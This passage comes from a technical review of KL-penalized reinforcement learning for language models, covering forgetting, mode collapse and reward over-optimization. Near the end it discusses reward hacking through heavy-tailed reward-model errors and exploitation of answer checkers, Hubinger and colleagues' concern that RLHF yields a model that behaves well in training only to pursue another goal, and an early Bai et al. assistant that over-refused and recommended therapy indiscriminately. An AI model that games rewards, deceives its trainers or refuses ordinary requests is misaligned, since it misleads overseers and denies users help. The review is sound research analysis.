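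GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and GRPO without one produced similar gains on the trained task and similar losses on the others, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. Supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers caused far more forgetting. On Countdown, it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 25.5 points but lowered its average on the other tasks by 36.4 points. GRPO with the penalty raised Countdown accuracy by 60.4 points with no loss on the other tasks.

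Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy data. REINFORCE without an advantage estimate learned less than GRPO but also forgot little in most cases. So did supervised fine-tuning when the model generated new training responses at the start of each epoch. The penalty is probably not the main reason these models kept their other abilities. It may still have reduced their KL, since the runs with and without it were compared only on accuracy. Accuracy may not reflect KL, as the LoRA policy had drifted several times further without losing any win rate.

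Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO and no KL penalty on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. They sampled 64 responses per prompt and gave each a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared them with supervised fine-tuned models. At the same accuracy on the new task, the reinforcement learning models did better on six unrelated benchmarks. On the chemistry task, they also had a much smaller KL from the starting model. Matching accuracy matters because reinforcement learning could otherwise have stayed closer by learning less.

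To find out which feature of reinforcement learning was responsible, Shenfeld and colleagues tested two more methods. One trained on the policy's own responses but ignored the wrong ones, and behaved like GRPO. The other trained on other models' right and wrong responses, and behaved like supervised fine-tuning. These results agree with the explanation in *Retaining by Doing*. Lambert's textbook discusses both papers under the heading of implicit regularization.

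They also tested whether rounding in the hardware arithmetic restrained training. In bfloat16, a low-precision number format, many updates were too small to change the stored weight. With 32-bit numbers these updates were no longer lost, but performance was identical, so rounding doesn't seem to explain the results.

The language models were trained for one pass over the prompts, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that training them to convergence is difficult because it takes so much compute. The results therefore show how far a policy moves to reach a given accuracy, but give little evidence of where it would end up at convergence.

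### Distance from the nearest solution

*RL's Razor* also makes a stronger claim, that among all the policies that solve a task, on-policy training tends towards the one nearest in KL to the starting model. There is a simple way to check this for right-or-wrong rewards. Suppose the reference answers a prompt correctly with probability p₀ and the trained policy with probability p. However the policy achieves this,

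KL(π‖π_ref) ≥ p log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) log[ (1 − p)/(1 − p₀) ]

A policy reaches a given accuracy with the smallest possible KL divergence from the reference model only if training keeps the relative probabilities of the correct responses unchanged, and does the same for the wrong ones. Such a policy is also the exact optimum of the KL-regularized objective for some β. Going from 10% to 90% correct requires a divergence of at least 1.76 nats, so any divergence beyond that wasn't needed for the gain in accuracy.

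KL(π_ref‖π), which swaps the arguments, has a similar minimum of at most log(1/(1 − p)) when accuracy has risen. For a policy that still fails 1% of the time, that minimum is at most 4.6 nats. Chen and colleagues measured KL(π_ref‖π) for their two smallest models, with β = 0.05 for GRPO. In the table, self-training means supervised fine-tuning on the starting model's own correct answers, and a negative loss is an improvement.

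| Model and task | Self-training: KL | Self-training: loss on other tasks | GRPO: KL | GRPO: loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4 | 6.9 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 39.3 | 34.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 | 25.3 | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 3.0 | 14.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 | 19.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

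The GRPO policies may be fairly near the minimum on the first two tasks, but they are not on Countdown. The nearest policy would be 34.9 nats away only if it failed less than once in 10¹⁵ attempts on a typical prompt. Most of the movement must have come from changes unrelated to correctness, perhaps in the wording or length of the answers. GRPO stayed close only in comparison with self-training, which moved more than ten times as far.

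The Countdown policies can't be π* either. For rewards of 0 and 1, the formula for the optimum gives

log [ π_ref(y)/π*(y) ] = log Z − r(y)/β ≤ 1/β

With β = 0.05, the optimum is therefore at most 20 nats from the reference, measured by KL(π_ref‖π). Both policies went further than that, so they overshot the optimum, at least by this measure. Several features of the training could explain the overshoot. The learning rate for these small models was 20 times the rate for the larger ones. GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakens the penalty. A penalty in the loss also acts only on text the trained policy still writes, whereas KL(π_ref‖π) averages over text from the starting model.

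### Does the distance predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that KL(π_ref‖π) on the new task predicts how much a model forgets. Much of their evidence comes from a small network that labels images of handwritten digits. Any digit of the right parity counts as correct, so an image of a 4 has five acceptable labels, and many different policies can be perfectly accurate. The researchers pretrained the network on images of digits and clothing, then trained it only on digits and tracked how much it forgot about clothing. A quadratic function of the KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting for this network and 71% for the language models.

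The relation was weaker in *Retaining by Doing*, where the correlation across models, methods and tasks was 0.52. The Llama model moved 70.6 nats under GRPO on Countdown and lost no points, but it moved 39.3 nats under self-training on general knowledge and lost 34.6 points. The KL values come from different tasks, which may explain part of the disagreement.

The two papers also report conflicting results from training directly on the nearest solution. In the digits experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the always-correct distribution closest to the starting model and used it to label the training images. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Self-training caused a great deal of forgetting, even though it has almost the same target. Discarding a model's wrong answers leaves samples from the always-correct distribution nearest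 to that model.

The number of samples could account for this. Self-training had at most five answers per prompt, and two passes over so few long texts can teach a model to repeat them instead of learning the distribution they came from. GRPO draws new responses at every step, so each has little influence. If this explanation is right, fresh sampling restrains the policy in a way that a nearby target alone does not.

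On-policy training, which uses fresh samples from the current policy, does not always prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues simulated training with two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for a new task. A policy that already had a separate peak near the new task could move that peak and leave the old one almost intact. As they moved the new task further away, the on-policy method began to forget too.

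### Nearest solution or likeliest solution

Shenfeld and colleagues support the claim about nearest solutions with a theorem for right-or-wrong rewards. The theorem treats training as two alternating steps. The first discards the policy's wrong responses, which leaves the nearest always-correct distribution, at a KL of log(1/p) from the current policy, where p is the policy's probability of a correct response. The second fits the policy to that distribution as closely as the policy's form allows. Under certain conditions, repeating these steps leads to the always-correct policy nearest to the starting point. The theorem is relevant to reinforcement learning because a policy-gradient step points in the same direction as a gradient step towards the distribution from the first step.

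The theorem assumes that the policies form an exponential family in which every response keeps some probability, and that this family contains an always-correct policy. Taken literally, these conditions conflict whenever a wrong response exists, so the theorem can only describe a limit that the policy approaches. Shenfeld and colleagues note that neural networks generally don't form exponential families, which may prevent exact convergence.

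A more serious problem is that one gradient step doesn't fit the policy to its target. The theorem allows an imperfect fit if the errors over the whole run have a finite sum. For a policy with a separate logit for every response, the error at each step is roughly the failure rate, 1 − p. With ordinary gradients, the failure rate falls in proportion to 1/t, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the condition fails. With the natural policy gradient, the failure rate falls exponentially, so the sum is finite.

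The ordinary gradient in fact leads somewhere else, because its push on each logit also depends on the response's probability. Every correct response has the advantage 1 − p, so for two correct responses a and b,

d/dt log [ π(a)/π(b) ] = (1 − p) [ π(a) − π(b) ]

The more likely response therefore keeps gaining probability relative to the less likely one. In the toy case, suppose the second and third responses are correct and the first is wrong. The reference model gives the two correct responses probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01, so the third response has a 10% share of the correct answers. The table shows how this share changes as training without a penalty raises the success rate.

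| Success rate | Third response's share, nearest policy | Third response's share, ordinary gradient | KL from reference, nearest policy | KL from reference, ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (start) | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 10% | 3.9% | 0.511 | 0.524 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.4% | 1.758 | 1.815 |
| 99% | 10% | 0.4% | 2.225 | 2.311 |
| 100% (limit) | 10% | 0% | 2.303 | 2.408 |

With unlimited training, the third response disappears even though it is correct. This is hard to detect from the KL, which differs by only 0.105 nats between the final policies. In general, collapse onto one correct response adds log(1/s) to the minimum KL, where s is that response's share of the probability originally assigned to correct responses. For long texts, even the most likely correct response usually has a tiny share, so complete collapse could add many nats.

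Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, describe the same endpoint in a model where the policy first chooses a strategy and then writes an answer. Without KL regularization, the policy collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. They also prove that if training converges with a positive β, and β is then taken towards zero, the strategies that survive in the limit keep their original proportions.

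A tiny penalty and no penalty therefore have different endpoints. In the toy case, the optimum for β = 0.001 keeps the 10% share, but training may take extremely long to reach it. Once nearly all responses are correct, only the penalty pushes the third response back up, with a strength proportional to β and to the response's own probability. With β = 0.001, the policy would first narrow almost as if there were no penalty, and a training run of realistic length would probably end before the proportions recovered.

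The digits experiment is at least consistent with this. The labels that beat reinforcement learning came from the nearest always-correct distribution. If reinforcement learning had also reached that distribution, the labels should have had little advantage.

### Strategies on other problems

Training on one set of prompts also changes the policy on prompts it has never seen. In the model that Cheng and colleagues analyse, each prompt has fixed features, and prompts with overlapping features share what the policy learns. On a new prompt x′, the probability of strategy z after training is

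π_t(z|x′) ∝ π₀(z|x′) ∏_i [ π_t(z|x_i) / π₀(z|x_i) ]^{c_i}

where π₀ is the starting policy, the product runs over the training prompts x_i, and c_i measures how much each overlaps with x′. As β shrinks towards zero, the only strategies left on the new prompt are those with the most support from the training prompts, weighted by overlap.

Suppose strategies A and B both work on one training prompt, only A works on another, and a new prompt overlaps equally with both training prompts. A has twice the support of B, so B disappears from the new prompt. If only B works there, the policy now always fails on that prompt. Staying as close as possible to the reference on the training prompts doesn't prevent this kind of forgetting.

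Cheng and colleagues looked for such changes in Qwen3-14B-Base after 200 steps of GRPO on mathematics problems. They collected 16 responses to each of 240 questions before and after training, and used a language model to identify the strategy in each response. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, so the range of strategies clearly narrowed but was far from collapsing.

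About 13% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that was missing from the starting model's 16 responses to the same question. The starting model may already have been able to produce these strategies, because one with a probability of 5% would be missing from 16 samples 44% of the time.

Changes in rare strategies can also affect how many problems a model solves when it gets many attempts. In mathematics, training mostly raised accuracy on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task that the starting model rarely solved, single-attempt accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved at least once rose from 34% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues prove that shifting probability among existing strategies can produce either result, so an increase in the share solved at least once doesn't prove that the model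 has learned new strategies.

### Longer runs and reference resets

Research on longer training mostly follows accuracy as compute increases. ScaleRL, a 2025 study by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, fits a curve with a ceiling:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [ 1 + (C_mid/C)^B ]

Here R is performance, C is compute, R₀ is the initial performance and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which performance is halfway between R₀ and A, and B sets the steepness. According to Cheng and colleagues, ScaleRL checked its predictions on longer runs, using held-out problems of the same kind as the training data.

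Cheng and colleagues also tested the formula on other kinds of problem. They fitted it to the first 200 steps of two runs, then extended both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. For comparison, they fitted a curve with no ceiling, a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. After step 200, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code bent towards a ceiling. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

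They also show that both formulas approximate the same training dynamics over a limited range, with errors below 1% when the probability of choosing a valid strategy changes by up to 30 percentage points. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for a ceiling until the curve has clearly started to bend.

Even a real ceiling needn't be the KL-regularized optimum. In the two-response case without a penalty, the success rate eventually approaches 1 − 1/(2t), which has the form of the ScaleRL curve with A = 1 and B = 1. If a real run levels off well below 100%, something other than this slow convergence must be limiting it. The policy may never sample a correct answer to some problems, or what it learns may not carry over to held-out problems.

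*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) combines prolonged training with reference resets. Cheng and colleagues cite it as reporting that long training widens the range of problems a model can solve, in contrast to studies that found a narrower range after reinforcement learning.

If every stage converged, resets could hardly improve accuracy when answers are scored only as right or wrong. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, the first optimum raises the success rate from 1% to 99.6%. A second stage would cut the failure rate to about two in ten million and add less than 0.1 nats to the KL from the original reference. A large improvement after a reset would therefore suggest that the previous stage had stopped well short of its optimum.

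Resets may help such unfinished stages because, when every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, only the penalty acts, and its pull towards the reference is zero right after a reset. The reported KL also restarts at zero, so measuring it only from the latest reference will understate how far the model has moved since the start of training.

### Runs in which the reward levels off

Some runs continue until the reward levels off. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model and applied GRPO to checkpoints saved along the way, with a KL coefficient of 0.001. They made ten passes over the problems and sampled 32 responses per problem on each pass. That is 320 responses per problem, about 40 times as many as each InstructGPT prompt received. For all the checkpoints, the reward levelled off on the training and validation problems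 and on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics.

A small model can therefore train until its reward stops improving and still not reach π*. With β = 0.001, π* multiplies the starting model's odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴, so it would almost always solve any problem that the starting model had a realistic chance of solving. Even if the penalty in the loss has the wrong gradient described earlier, the policy at convergence would fail at most about 0.1% of the time. But the checkpoint that had seen 4 billion tokens improved only from about 2% to 18% on GSM8K.

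The model didn't train on these test problems, so poor generalization may explain much of the difference. But the formula for π* gives an optimum for every prompt, and on the test prompts this policy was clearly far from it. Bansal and colleagues don't report the KL from the reference or the distance to π*.

In a separate experiment on either easy or hard problems, training with 64 responses per problem instead of 5 didn't raise the plateau, and final performance was similar. An answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 95% of groups of 5 but only 53% of groups of 64, so group size probably wasn't the main limit in these runs.

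On harder competition problems, reinforcement learning applied directly to the pretrained checkpoints reached lower accuracy than the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Both used the same network, so the network could represent a more accurate policy than direct reinforcement learning found. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining narrowed the gap, but enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters did not close it. The policy a run can reach seems to depend heavily on what the starting model already does fairly often.

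The starting model also affected whether the policy narrowed. When Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained checkpoint, accuracy rose with both one attempt and 32 attempts. When they applied it after supervised fine-tuning on the same problems, accuracy rose with one attempt but fell slightly with 32.

Some early checkpoints gave very different results with different random seeds, and for these the convergence plots show a favourable seed. For example, two runs from the 4-billion-token checkpoint had almost identical training rewards throughout, but only one improved substantially on GSM8K. The other barely improved with a single attempt and got worse with 32, and its validation reward came only from partial credit for formatting. Both runs had the same π*, so at most one of them could have reached it.

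## Designed restraint or by-product: the positions and their consequences

People who say that a trained model stays close to its reference "by design" may mean that the developers chose roughly how far the model would move (intent), that changing β would change where the policy ends up (control), or that the policy would stay about as close if training continued (persistence). A run that has reached π* has both control and persistence, but a run that stopped short can have any combination of the three.

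### Intent, control and persistence

The penalty coefficient β and the run length t both control where training ends, to varying degrees. On the natural-gradient path described earlier, a penalized run ends at the exact optimum for an effective coefficient of β/(1 − e^(−βt)). The table shows how much this coefficient changes when a team doubles β or t.

| βt | Effect of doubling β | Effect of doubling the run |
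|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +5% | −48% |
| 1 | +46% | −27% |
| 3 | +91% | −5% |

On this path, β determines where the policy ends only when βt is large, which is also when further training changes little. When βt is small, the length of the run determines the endpoint and the penalty hardly matters.

With other training methods, a policy's closeness to the reference may be adjustable or lasting, but not necessarily both. In the LoRA experiment, removing the penalty raised the KL about sixfold, so β had some control, but the KL was still rising in every run. A policy trained with right-or-wrong rewards and no penalty stays close to the reference even though nobody chose that closeness and there is no β to adjust. Once it always answers correctly, every advantage is zero and it stops moving. In the toy version with two correct responses, such a run can't end more than 2.408 nats from the reference,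 however long it lasts.

Intent can also exist without the other two. The InstructGPT team chose the distance in the sense that they kept the checkpoints people rated highest, and would presumably have kept more distant ones if people had preferred them. But their selection rule didn't use J, so they weren't aiming at π*, and a longer run could have moved the policy further. Ziegler and colleagues' adaptive controller combines the three differently. They clearly chose the target in nats, and the controller keeps enforcing it, but the initial β has little lasting effect.

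Four runs, combining two values of β with two run lengths, would give a first measurement of control and persistence. Evidence of the designers' intent has to come from what they wrote.

### What the designers wrote

Ziegler and colleagues wanted varied, coherent text and a reward model that stayed reliable. In their sentiment experiment, letting the policy move further from the original model earned more reward but produced less natural text, so their KL targets reflected a judgment about quality. In runs with online data collection, they supplemented the KL penalty by gathering comparisons of the policy's new outputs and retraining the reward model 19 times to keep it reliable.

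Stiennon and colleagues said the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing to a single mode and keeps its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues added it to reduce over-optimization of the reward model. These are reasons to limit how far the policy moves, which a short run also does, and none of them requires the policy to reach π*.

The intent to restrain the model is weakest in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Bai and colleagues adopted the KL penalty from Stiennon and colleagues, set β to 0.001 and doubted that the penalty was needed. They chose PPO to stabilize training, which is a different aim from keeping the model close to its reference.

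An early problem in that project shows how poorly a single β and budget can suit different prompts. Many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. They recommended therapy, for example, whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness. Refusals score well on harmful requests and are easy to learn, whereas helpful answers take more skill. The team partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

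### Hubinger and colleagues on conditioned predictors

Which restraint is at work matters for the argument of *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023). The paper treats a pretrained language model as a predictor, and a prompt as a condition on what it predicts. Its "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that RLHF also produces a conditioned predictor, for example one that predicts text given that the text is helpful. Hubinger and colleagues worry that RLHF could instead produce an agent that optimizes for reward, or one that behaves well in training only because this serves some other goal. Developers could make a predictor safer by choosing its condition carefully, but this wouldn't stop such an agent from pursuing its goal.

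If training with a KL penalty ended at the posterior that Korbak and colleagues describe, the penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true. Hubinger and colleagues don't believe this mathematical result covers implicit restraint, such as early stopping or PPO's limit on each step. But they consider convergence results only suggestive of what happens in practice, and they take the overlapping gold-reward curves in Gao and colleagues' experiments as a sign that the difference between a penalty and implicit restraint may not matter much.

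They are right to doubt that the result covers PPO, although early stopping does give an exact posterior with the natural policy gradient. The evidence for their reassurance is weaker. They acknowledge that the penalized policies earned more proxy reward and so had learned something different. Equal average scores can't settle whether the hypothesis is true, because it concerns how a model generalizes, not how much reward it gets.

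The hypothesis must also restrict which conditions count. For any policy π, setting the reward to β log(π/π_ref) makes π the exact optimum. Every trained policy is therefore a posterior for some reward, and the hypothesis is trivial unless that reward is close to the one the developers used. Even then, the condition may be unclear. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training for helpfulness could produce a prediction of a very helpful AI or of an AI pretending to be helpful. They suggest setting the reward to the logarithm of an estimated probability, or at least bounding it, which limits how far the posterior can move from the prior.

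They see mode collapse as one clear departure from the Bayesian limit. In mode collapse, a policy finds one kind of high-reward response and stops exploring others that may be equally good. They attribute this to the direction of the KL divergence. Pretraining penalizes a model for giving low probability to things people say, while RLHF penalizes it for saying things people wouldn't approve of. A model can avoid the RLHF penalty by repeating a few safe responses.

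### When the optimum itself is narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, with the usual settings, the optimum itself often has little variety, so a model can collapse even with unlimited compute and perfect optimization. At β = 0.001, for instance, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds of one response over another by about 10⁴³.

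They also reject the explanation based on the direction of the divergence. The direction matters when a simple distribution with one peak is fitted to a varied target, because it determines whether the fit covers the whole target or matches one part of it. A flexible model can match the whole target in either direction, and its variety then depends on the target.

In their account, β decides between common responses and high-scoring ones. One of their simulations has two good responses with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and reference log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. The optimum gives them equal probability when

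β = (1.0 − 0.75) / (−4.05 + 5.95) ≈ 0.13

It favors the more common response when β is above this value and the higher-scoring response when β is below it. In the simulation, the switch occurred between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that KL regularization prevents mode collapse, in the sense that the optimum gives every action a non-zero probability. This is consistent with the previous result, and both are correct, because a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will still never appear in practice. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the situation better. Maximizing expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and the KL penalty only opposes that pressure, so the penalty works only with careful tuning.

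GX-Chen and colleagues' other main case is less convincing as an explanation of collapse. When correct answers earn equal rewards, the optimum keeps their original proportions, so the objective neither favours nor removes the rarer answer.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this case by training Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With the ordinary objective, all but one run settled on a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. A run that stops giving one of the numbers has moved past the theoretical optimum, unless the base model almost never gave that number. Runs that settled on different numbers can't all have been optimal, since every optimum has the same ratio of 1s to 2s. The ordinary gradient's tendency to favour the more likely of two correct responses would explain most of this collapse.

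*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* states in the abstract of its 2026 conference version that the objective causes the loss of diversity "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". This conclusion is sound when rewards are unequal and β is small, but the algorithm matters when rewards are equal. An online post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, also faults the algorithm and proposes an update that gives each action only a finite amount of reinforcement.

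GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to change the target. They pick a good response z as an anchor and give every other response y above a reward threshold the reward

r(z) + β log [ π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) ]

In the toy case with two correct responses, each with a reward of 1, this raises the third response's reward to 2.10 at β = 0.5. The optimum then gives each correct response a probability of 0.298, instead of keeping their ratio at 9 to 1. On the number task, many runs with the new reward produced 1 and 2 about equally often. Training can evidently respond to a changed target even when it doesn't converge. But the new reward also pushes up rare correct answers from the first step, so the result doesn't show that these runs reached the optimum.

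### Reward errors that the penalty doesn't limit

A policy can also stay exactly as close to the reference model as its designers intended and still exploit the reward model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the proxy reward into true quality and an error, and shows that the outcome depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential in x.

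Suppose that under the reference policy, the probability of a reward above x is x⁻³ for x above 1. Rewards above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. A policy that raises this probability to 0.5% and otherwise behaves like the reference increases its mean reward by about 7.5, with a KL divergence from the reference of only 0.072 nats. The same increase requires even less divergence when it comes from more extreme rewards. Raising the probability of rewards above a million to 0.0005% also adds about 7.5, with a divergence of 0.00014 nats.

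The KL penalty can thus be arbitrarily small for any gain in reward. If the extreme rewards come from errors, the policy gets a very high score while its true quality stays about the same as the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. With such heavy-tailed rewards, Z is infinite for every β, so J has no maximum and π* doesn't exist. Rewards for texts of limited length have a maximum, so real reward models can't be heavy-tailed in this strict sense, but a few extreme responses could still dominate Z.

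The KL penalty works as intended when the reward errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, if quality has no upper limit, the optimum's true quality grows without limit as the penalty's weight β falls.

Two open reward models have been tested for heavy tails, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly Gaussian, which suggests light tails, but its scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A search for adversarial texts found little reward to exploit. A policy that gave the best text found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 units of reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out heavy tails.

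Light-tailed reward errors can still lead to over-optimization if they depend on the quality of the response. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the reward is noisy for responses of ordinary quality and exact for all others. Almost every response with an extremely high reward is then an ordinary one with a large error. Kwa and colleagues think such dependence is the likely reason for the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues observed, since light-tailed independent errors would not produce it. They conclude that the penalty in the objective can't be the only explanation for RLHF's success.

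Limited sampling may also partly explain why PPO stops short of the optimum. In the numerical example, 2 million responses from the reference model, as many as Ziegler and colleagues used in a whole run, would have a 0.2% chance of including even one with a reward above 1,000. PPO can't reinforce a response it doesn't sample. This protection is a by-product of the training method, and it weakens as the number of samples grows.

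### What the positions predict for larger budgets

The positions differ most clearly in what they predict will happen if developers spend more on reinforcement learning. The predictions in the table are for a fixed β and reward.

| What keeps the policy close | Over-optimization | Retained abilities | Model as a conditioned predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty with a moderate β | Levels off near π* | Losses level off | Description improves as the run approaches π* |
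| Penalty with a very small β | Continues towards the highest-scoring responses | Variety falls, even with perfect training | Still a posterior, but a very narrow one |
| Limited budget | Worsens once the policy passes the best KL | Losses grow with KL | Description gets worse if the policy leaves the path of exact optima |
| On-policy updates | No clear prediction for learned rewards | Mostly remain, even without a penalty | Holds if training finds the nearest correct policy |

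Bai and colleagues' robustness test supports the budget prediction for over-optimization. They split their comparison data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one for reinforcement learning. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 samples. After that, the model used in training gave the policy higher scores than the other. The penalty evidently didn't prevent over-optimization when the run continued, though it began later with larger reward models.

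In Hubinger and colleagues' view, a larger budget should do little harm if the team still stops at the same KL. Kwa and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because heavy-tailed errors can do damage at a fixed KL, and more samples make training more likely to find them. With such errors, Kwa and colleagues expect a KL cap or an adaptive controller to leave true quality near the reference model's. Right-or-wrong rewards remove the danger of extreme scores, but a policy can still exploit mistakes in the program that checks its answers.

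How well a model retains its old abilities depends on what the optimum is, as well as how far the model moves toward it. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a reward whose optimum is exactly the desired mixture of an old and a new distribution. With that reward, training closer to convergence would preserve the old behaviour in the right proportion. Ordinary rewards do not guarantee this, and the usual KL penalty applies only to the training prompts.

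*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several penalties on a small problem with many correct answers, using exact gradients. The standard penalties, including KL in both directions, either lowered the share of correct answers or changed the proportions among them more than the paper's own method did. If all correct answers earn the same reward, any change in those proportions under the usual KL penalty is a sign of unfinished training, and more steps should reverse it. Under the budget explanation, longer training should instead lead to greater losses.

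A small KL is weak evidence that a model can be treated as a conditioned predictor. A policy 20 nats from the reference could always behave in a way that the reference does in only about two of every billion responses. Bai and colleagues tentatively suggest a different boundary, the point where reward stops rising in proportion to the square root of KL. Until then, training might only be concentrating the model on behaviour it already had, and a departure from this relationship might mark the learning of new skills. Longer runs are more likely to cross such a boundary.

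Hubinger and colleagues worry more specifically that RLHF might lead a model to choose its own actions with the machinery it needed in pretraining to predict how people pursue goals. They think a KL penalty, or pretraining data mixed into the reinforcement learning, should force the model to remain capable of general prediction. InstructGPT's training included both. If only short training budgets have prevented this change so far, developers who extend their runs will need one of those safeguards to be strong enough to affect the policy.
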